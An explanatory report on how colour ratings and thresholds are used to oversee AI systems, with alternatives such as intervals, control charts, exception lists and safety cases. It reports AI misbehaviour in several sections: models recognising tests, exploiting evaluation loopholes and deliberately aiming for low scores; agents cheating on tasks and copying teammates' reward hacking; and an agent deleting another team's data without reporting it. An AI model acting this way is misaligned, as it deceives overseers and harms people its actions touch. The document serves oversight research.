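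Their main reason is that a developer can't take a release back. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can check users' identities, filter requests, block accounts and withdraw the model. Framework 2.0 relies on such controls in the yellow zone, but they don't work on a copy that someone has downloaded. Users can also remove the copy's safety training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

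In the July 2025 scores, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, was one of only two in the green zone for biological knowledge. It had a safety score of 63.6, largely because it refused all the openly dangerous requests and 74% of the subtler ones. Its weights are public, so anyone could try to remove its refusals. Without any refusals, its score would fall to 20.1, far into the yellow zone, although its knowledge would be unchanged.

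Under the new framework, the colours apply to the release, and the developer has to consider altered versions too:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or running the model on its own servers |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

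Green requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even after someone has maliciously retrained the model. This is a demanding condition, and testers have to attack the model themselves to check it. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and became downloadable only after safety evaluations. The example shows that a developer can follow such a process, but it isn't independent evidence that the process works, because Z.AI helped to write the framework.

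Under the framework, developers should decide how far to lower a line by weighing four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable only in years when laboratories screen every DNA order. This approach is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify a number of points, and two developers could easily reach different colours for the same model.

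One argument for relaxing the line is that another open model adds little risk if people can already get the same ability cheaply elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept lighter checks for models well below the frontier, but warn that small increases can add up over many releases. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step, much as a project can stay green by moving its baseline every year.

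If a model turns out to be red after its release, the developer can no longer suspend it. The framework then relies on measures by others, such as hosting sites and the people who build on the model.

### Named levels at three developers

The large American developers use words instead of colours, but their levels are ordinal scales too. These are the 2025 versions of their policies, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares:

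| Policy | Levels | Who decides | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Capability thresholds tied to numbered AI Safety Levels | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The security and usage safeguards of the next level |
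| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels for each area of risk | Internal governance bodies | Safeguards, and a review of the written case for safety before release |

All three developers make the final decision themselves. Unlike the Shanghai colours, their levels have direct consequences, but the people who apply those levels also want to release the model.

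The policies changed in different directions during 2025. OpenAI's framework originally had four levels, from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version dropped Low and Medium, which had triggered little, so each remaining level now comes with a duty. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory later rated most models yellow for persuasion, an ability for which OpenAI no longer had a level. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

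In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest change, replacing its policy with a third version that relies less on preset levels and more on regular written risk reports. One reason was that the levels had proved more ambiguous than expected. When models came close to a level, the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

### Warning thresholds below the real one

Developers test models only periodically, so a model can cross a dangerous threshold between tests. To prevent this, they can set a warning threshold below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind calls its version an alert threshold, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines have the same purpose.

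The gap between the warning threshold and the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve and how much the tests miss. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of hazardous laboratory tasks. The developer tests every three months, and its models gain at most 10 points in that time. Skilled outsiders can also get a model to score 8 points higher than the developer's testers can. The warning threshold has to be 80 − 10 − 8 = 62%. A model that scores 61% today may really be capable of 69%, and could reach 79% just before the next test. If progress doubled to 20 points a quarter, the model could reach 89% and become dangerous before the developer tested it again.

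Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that pace, if the limit were set at eight-hour tasks, a warning at four-hour tasks would give seven months' notice. Testing for the two Shanghai reports ended almost seven months apart, so an agent could have gone from the warning level to the limit without either report recording a level in between.

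This calculation also needs a value for the real threshold. The Shanghai yellow lines are numbers, but the red lines are descriptions of disasters, so nobody can measure the distance between them. A model that crosses a yellow line could be years away from crossing the red one, or could have crossed it already.

A warning also has to lead to action. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added safeguards while it continued to investigate whether the model had reached the critical level. This is similar to investigating an amber rating, with some protection in place, before deciding whether to pause the system.

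### How exact the thresholds are

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and to explain how these guide their decisions. Developers' 2025 policies are clearer about what to do after a model crosses a threshold than about how to tell that it has. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's corresponding threshold required that a model be able to "significantly" help people with basic technical training. Careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results meet either standard.

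Shanghai AI Laboratory's numerical yellow lines are easy to apply, since anyone can check whether 58.3% is less than 60%, but it is unclear why the danger should start at 60%. Thresholds described in words are harder to apply but closer to the harm that people care about. Ideally, experiments would link the number to real harm, for example by measuring how much further novices get in a laboratory with a model's help. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and a new model may come out before they finish.

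In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment of twelve of the policies. It scored them between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Most developers had not put a number on the risk they would accept or said which abilities would make them stop development. The scores depend on the assessors' choice of criteria, and a policy's score may not reflect how carefully the developer follows it. Still, without a stated limit on risk, nobody can tell whether a developer's green rating is false.

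A precise threshold also needs trustworthy scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of scientists, found that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Tse and colleagues report. Shanghai AI Lab showed that some models can also aim for a particular low score when someone tells them to. A result just under a line may therefore reflect how a model behaves in tests and not what it can do. (The perplexity limit that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would be more exact, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable.)

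### Arguing about whether a model has crossed

Developers have good reasons for using discrete levels despite these problems. A company that promises to add safeguards at a certain level will find it harder to justify skipping them when a profitable model is ready. Staff can prepare the safeguards early, and outsiders can see if the company breaks its promise. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions as the risk grows would be harder to check, because it would be unclear what it required. Levels also let a company act before it is certain of the risk.

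The objection to thresholds is that they turn a discussion about risk into an argument about which side of the line a model is on. Crossing a threshold is burdensome for the developer, so it has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive, and the evidence often will be inconclusive because the definitions are so general.

By contrast, in two well-known cases from 2025, companies applied a stricter level before they were certain that the model required it, which is what levels are supposed to make possible. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model met the definition. But both companies already had the safeguards ready and could still release their products,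 so these cases don't show what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant cancelling a release.

The score at which a developer acts can depend heavily on whether it must prove that a threshold has been crossed or prove that it has not. If the threshold is a score of 60 and the test has a margin of error of 8 points either way, a developer that acts only on proof of a crossing will wait for a score above 68. One that acts unless it can rule out a crossing will start at 52. The burden of proof therefore moves the working threshold by 16 points, while lowering the official threshold from 60 to 55 would move it by only 5.

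Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber rating follows the first rule, and the two American decisions follow the second. For an ability that could kill thousands of people, the second seems right, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. But as models improve, developers will be able to rule out such abilities less often, so more models will be placed at the higher level. If nearly all of them are, readers will learn as little from a model's level as they do from an amber rating on a British government project.

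## What can replace or repair a colour rating

An organisation that distrusts its colour ratings can repair them or give its overseers something else to read. Repairs take less work because the board paper keeps its layout and nobody has to learn a new format. They mainly improve how people choose a colour and how up to date it is. They restore little of the detail that three levels leave out, so an organisation that needs this detail has to report more than a colour.

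### Written criteria and an independent rater

Written criteria for each colour make it more likely that two people will rate the same system the same way. Under NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*, a project's schedule is green if the project is on time or ahead, amber if it is behind but has realistic plans to recover, and red if it is likely to finish late. Similar definitions cover costs, benefits, governance, skills and other areas. Reviewers choose the overall colour by judgement rather than by adding up the ratings for each area, and a project can be green even if one of their recommendations is urgent.

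The word "realistic" still allows a lot of optimism. Another NISTA rule may help more, because it requires reviewers to rate the project as they found it, without counting the improvements they are about to recommend. The manager of the imaginary benefits assistant changed its cell from amber to green because the supplier had just shipped a fix. Under a similar rule, the cell would have stayed amber until someone had measured whether the fix worked.

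Written criteria for each colour give the overseer nothing extra to read, and an organisation has to write them only once. There seems to be no published test of whether they make NISTA's reviewers agree more often. The criteria also have to describe risk. GAO's 2016 audit found US agencies with clear rules that instead rated whether a team had done its paperwork.

An independent rater can correct for optimism bias and deliberate softening. Each major UK project has a senior responsible owner, the official accountable for it, who sends NISTA a rating every quarter. In its annual report, NISTA publishes its own rating instead of the owner's if the project has had active NISTA support or an independent review in the past six months. Otherwise it publishes the owner's rating from the last quarter of the financial year.

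A rating therefore depends most on the owner's judgement when nobody from outside has reviewed the project recently. Many of these projects have probably gone unreviewed because they are going well, but a reader of the national totals can't tell. Since owners report every quarter, NISTA probably has both an owner's rating and its own for many projects. If it published how often the two differ, readers would know how far to discount the ratings that nobody checked.

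Australia's guidance for independent reviewers of digital projects, *Considerations in determining a Delivery Confidence Assessment (DCA)*, allows a reviewer's colour to differ from the project's own if the paperwork doesn't match the problems that are appearing. It also encourages reviewers to explain briefly what their rating is based on, and asks them to note any factor they left out and why.

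Independent reviews take skilled people a lot of time, which is the main argument against using them for every system. The evidence for them is also indirect, because GAO's audit could show only that outsiders and owners disagree.

### A date, an arrow and a grey cell

Adding a date is the easiest repair. If a cell is marked "green, 4 August" and the supplier replaced the model in September, the board can see that the rating is out of date.

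An arrow showing the direction of change needs more care. Suppose auditors check 250 transcripts from the body's AI agent every month, and the agent's true unsafe rate stays at 1%. The number of unsafe transcripts will differ between two successive months 82% of the time, so the arrow will usually point up or down even though the true rate hasn't changed.

A control chart avoids this by plotting results over time between limits that mark the normal range of chance variation. At a steady rate of 1%, the agent averages 2.5 unsafe transcripts a month, and the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is 7.2. If an arrow appeared only at eight or more, chance would trigger it in about 0.4% of months. The body also needs a threshold for what is acceptable, because the limits only show whether a system has changed. An agent with a steady unsafe rate of 3% would average 7.5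 unsafe transcripts a month, well below its own upper limit of 15.6.

Hospitals have the most experience with replacing or repairing colour ratings. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, found that many interviewees worried about traffic lights tied to unrealistic targets. One described a board that was alarmed by a red flag reflecting only ordinary variation. Control limits mark the range expected from ordinary variation. In British data on heart attack care, *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* found that up to a third of results might be rated differently with control limits than with a fixed cut-off. Part of that difference arose because the researchers centred the limits on the hospital average rather than the target, so the figure overstates how many ratings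 were due to chance.

A grey cell marks something nobody has measured. Without it, readers tend to assume that the unmeasured thing is fine. NISTA exempted 17 of its 189 projects from a rating last year, and a dashboard that left them out would look more complete than it was. However, a manager who expects a red rating may choose not to measure. Grey therefore needs a consequence at least as strict as amber's, such as a ban on new permissions for the system until somebody has tested it.

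### A model that predicts the next red

NISTA's Early Warning System, which flags projects at risk of turning red, uses AI and data that departments already submit. A colour describes a project's present state, so a reliable flag would give officials extra time, and they would only have to notice one more mark on the page. NISTA reports that the tool has already been helpful, particularly for projects the agency is not actively monitoring, but gives no figures for its accuracy.

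Knowing what share of future reds the tool flags, and what share of its flags are right, would answer most of the question. Suppose 10 of the 138 green and amber projects will turn red within a year. If the tool flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will raise about 21 flags, of which 8 are right. That 38% hit rate is far from perfect, but it is much better than the 7% that officials would get by picking projects at random.

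The tool's accuracy is harder to measure once people act on its flags, because a project that gets help and stays amber looks like a false alarm. NISTA could avoid this problem by running the tool on old data and comparing its flags with what happened next.

A more serious weakness is that the tool predicts colours, many of which are chosen by project owners. If some owners never admit that a project is red, a model trained on their ratings will predict that similar projects are safe. An early-warning model for AI systems could avoid this by predicting something that auditors measure, such as whether a system will exceed its limit at the next audit.

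### Three green systems

The most direct replacement for a computed colour is the measured rate with its 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. Suppose the benefits body has three AI agents, accepts unsafe actions in at most 1% of transcripts, and rates an agent green if the measured rate is below that. All three of these agents are green:

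| Agent | Unsafe transcripts | Measured rate | 95% interval | Chance of a result this good at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 36% |
| Housing | 2 of 250 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.9% | 12% |
| Claims | 40 of 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.57% to 1.09% | under 0.1% |

The top of each interval is the true rate at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the appeals agent, solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 7.1%.

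The appeals agent has the best score but the least evidence behind it. Its rate of unsafe actions could be seven times the limit, so its actions should require a case worker's approval until auditors have checked more of them. If auditors check another 249 transcripts and find no unsafe actions, the total will reach the 299 needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The housing agent has the same measured rate as the claims agent, but its true rate could be almost three times the limit. There is no strong reason to stop the agent, but this uncertainty justifies auditing 1,000 of its transcripts next month instead of 250.

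The claims agent can keep running without extra audits. If it handles 20,000 cases a month, the body can expect between about 115 and 220 unsafe ones, which is precise enough to plan for. Its auditors would do better to read the 40 bad transcripts and look for a common cause.

A strict rule that required the whole interval to lie below 1% would fail all three agents, and the claims agent would need about 10,000 audits at its current rate to pass. A lenient rule that failed an agent only when the whole interval lay above 1% would pass all three. The intervals are useful because they show how much is still unknown about each agent, and the right response depends on that.

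The choice of rule also changes how much auditing managers want. Under the lenient rule, an agent with 50 audited transcripts counts as over the limit only when at least three are unsafe, a rate of 6%. With 5,000 audited, 65 unsafe transcripts (1.3%) are enough. A manager who fears a bad result would therefore audit as little as possible. Under the strict rule, the manager of a safe agent gains by auditing more.

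This evidence takes time to gather. At ten minutes a transcript, 50 audits take about 8 hours and 5,000 take more than 800. Once someone has explained intervals to the board, reading the results takes little longer than reading a colour.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives numbers where a RAG dashboard would give colours. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

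The numbers show differences that colours would hide. If red began at a cheating rate of 10%, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would both be red, although Flash cheats more than three times as often.

Numerical scores can also look more exact than they are. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which is only just outside that range and has its own margin of error. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is beyond doubt, but a buyer shouldn't choose between models with similar scores on this evidence. Reporting scores to one decimal place suggests more precision than the data support, and printing the interval beside each score largely corrects this.

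An interval around an average score doesn't show how the results vary between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model's fault might be easy to avoid or fix, while the second model could cheat in any task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check how the cheating is distributed.

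The score also counts every cheat equally. In one run Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 MB of data that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A benefits body would care much more about that than about a harmless shortcut.

The instructions in a test can matter as much as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The choice of denominator also matters. Under the original instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so a headline could correctly report cheated passes as 37% of all passes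 or 15% of all attempts.

An agent's teammates can also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. 33% of agents cheated in the first round when the shared record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for the same agents in a team.

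Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured cheating in July 2026 with an automated monitor and calls its rates lower bounds. 茄子 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology site in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs in AISI's tests. That is 14.1%, with an interval from about 11% to 18%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so if the monitor overlooked enough cases, the true rate is above the whole range. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly warns that its own cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

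Developers can also game a published score. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes gaming harder but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair. The company pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so readers have to trust the policy.

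### Numbers, words and colours in experiments

Weather researchers have directly compared warnings with percentages, because forecasters have to choose between them. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the night was icy. Some participants saw only the forecast temperature, some also saw the uncertainty in numbers, and some got advice on whether to salt, much like an official warning. Seeing the uncertainty in numbers improved decisions overall and made people trust the forecasts more.

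A road manager who knows the chance of ice can weigh it against the cost of salt, which a plain warning doesn't allow. The benefits body faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether an agent rated amber justifies a £5,000 check. But Joslyn and LeClerc's participants had one simple decision with known costs, and boards rarely do.

Words convey probability less well than numbers because people interpret them differently. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave people sentences from reports by the United Nations' climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could see the definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. NISTA's green rating means "highly likely" to succeed, without a number,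 so ministers may well interpret it differently.

The study of food labels in 12 countries found that colours have an advantage in ranking. This fits with using colours to decide which system to look at first and numbers to decide what to do about it.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

Managers could replace colour ratings with probability forecasts, stating the chance that each of their systems will exceed its limit at the next audit. The oversight body could then compare the forecasts with the results. It couldn't check an amber rating this way, because amber doesn't predict anything definite.

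The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

(1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a manager gives each of five agents a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, while a colleague says 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Only the fifth agent exceeds its limit. The manager's score is (4 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 5, or 0.18. The colleague's is (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.40²) / 5, or 0.04. Forecasting 20% for every agent would have scored 0.16, so the manager did worse than someone who knew only the overall failure rate. The difference over five forecasts could easily be luck, though, so the body would need dozens before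 it drew conclusions about anyone.

In theory, managers get the best expected score by reporting the risk they believe. A manager who believes the risk is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30% and 0.25 by reporting 10%, where lower is better. In practice, a difference of 0.04 is a weak incentive to be honest if the lower forecast also spares the manager a review.

Scoring forecasts works badly for rare disasters. If 2% of systems have a serious incident each year, a forecaster who always says 2% will score 0.0196 on average, and one who always says 0% will score 0.0200. Telling the two apart would take a very large number of forecasts. Scored forecasts therefore work better for frequent events, such as failed audits or late fixes, though the overseer still has to wait for the results.

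### A list of what went wrong

A list of exceptions describes each case that fell outside limits and omits the rest. It restores details that averages and colours remove, such as who was harmed and whether the same fault recurs. For the claims agent, the list would be its 40 unsafe transcripts. At five minutes each, an overseer could read them all in 3 hours 20 minutes, or the worst five in 25 minutes.

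Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, which users reported in public posts. An AI classifier sorted them by type and severity. It put 79% in the two mildest grades and 121 incidents (3.4%) in the worst grade, for irreversible or critical harm. An overseer with limited time could start with those 121, although nobody has verified the reports.

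A list of exceptions doesn't give the total number of tasks, so it can't show whether agents misbehave in one task in ten or one in a million. A rise from one month to the next might mean that agents got worse, that more people used them or that more people complained. A short list is also ambiguous, because a department where nobody checks transcripts will report no exceptions. A body that uses a list should state at the top how many cases were checked.

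### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. For the claims agent, the main claim might be that no claimant loses money for more than a day because the agent closed a claim without authority. Three smaller claims could support it: the agent rarely tries to close a claim without authority, the software blocks most attempts, and staff find and reverse the rest within a day. The audit of 5,000 transcripts supports the first, attempts by testers to get past the block would support the second, and a drill would support the third.

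This shows what the audit doesn't cover. If nobody has held a drill, the third claim has no evidence to support it, and a reader can see that without understanding the statistics. A roll-up of three coloured cells would hide how the parts depend on one another. The argument must also include its assumptions, for example that next month's claims will resemble the ones auditors checked.

Developers write safety cases about their own systems, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case was full of errors and missed the danger it should have caught. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.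 A safety case therefore needs a reader with the time, skill and standing to challenge it, which takes much more work than reading a colour. There seems to be no controlled comparison of safety with and without safety cases.

A written risk report sets out what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it chose, without having to build to a single claim. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based largely on the EU's code of practice, the developer writes a report before putting a model on the market and updates it whenever the risks change materially. A report can include doubts like Shanghai AI Lab's "unable to rule out", which a colour leaves out. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Developers therefore have a lot of freedom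 in choosing tests and criteria, and readers may struggle to compare two reports.

Length is the other problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards, each with several subsections. Mowshowitz reviewed it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), for a newsletter that regularly covers such documents, and tried to skip whatever looked as he expected. This is only one reader's habit, but a board member overseeing forty systems will probably skip much more, with less idea of what is unusual.

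### Keeping the evidence one step below the colour

Several of these formats can work together if the colour only directs attention. The board would see the same forty coloured cells it sees now, each with a date and the rater's name. Opening a cell would show the measured rate, its interval, a control chart and the exceptions. The safety case or full report would be one level below. Unlike an ordinary dashboard, this one would have a rule that nobody may approve, pause or expand a system on the colour alone.

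People may never open a green cell, so the body could require the board to open two at random every month. If 33 cells are green and three of them are false, two random picks have an 18% chance of including a false one. Over a year, the board has about a 90% chance of opening at least one, assuming the same three stay green throughout. At nine minutes each, the two checks would take 18 minutes of the board's hour, leaving less time for some of the amber and red systems.

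Some English hospitals already use control charts with an icon that sums up the data in colours and letters. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,287 charts in hospital board papers. Only 449 were control charts, and 63 of those had such an icon. Training that lasted no more than a day and a half raised the share of control charts from 7% to 21% in ten hospitals, although two of them still had none. In ten similar hospitals without training, the share went from 0.6% to 1.2%.

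Kudrna and colleagues counted charts but didn't study how boards used them. They cite research in which control charts helped hospital decision-makers judge variation, and a randomised trial that linked the charts to fewer bad outcomes after surgery. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024), in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*, also state that feedback of this kind can improve patients' outcomes, but they mean feedback to surgical teams, who are closer to the work than a board is and can change how they operate the next day.

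As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested the full layered design, in hospitals or for AI. A trial wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give two groups of board members the same forty imaginary systems, a few of them wrongly rated green, and let only one group open the cells. They could then count how many of the wrongly rated systems each group found within an hour.
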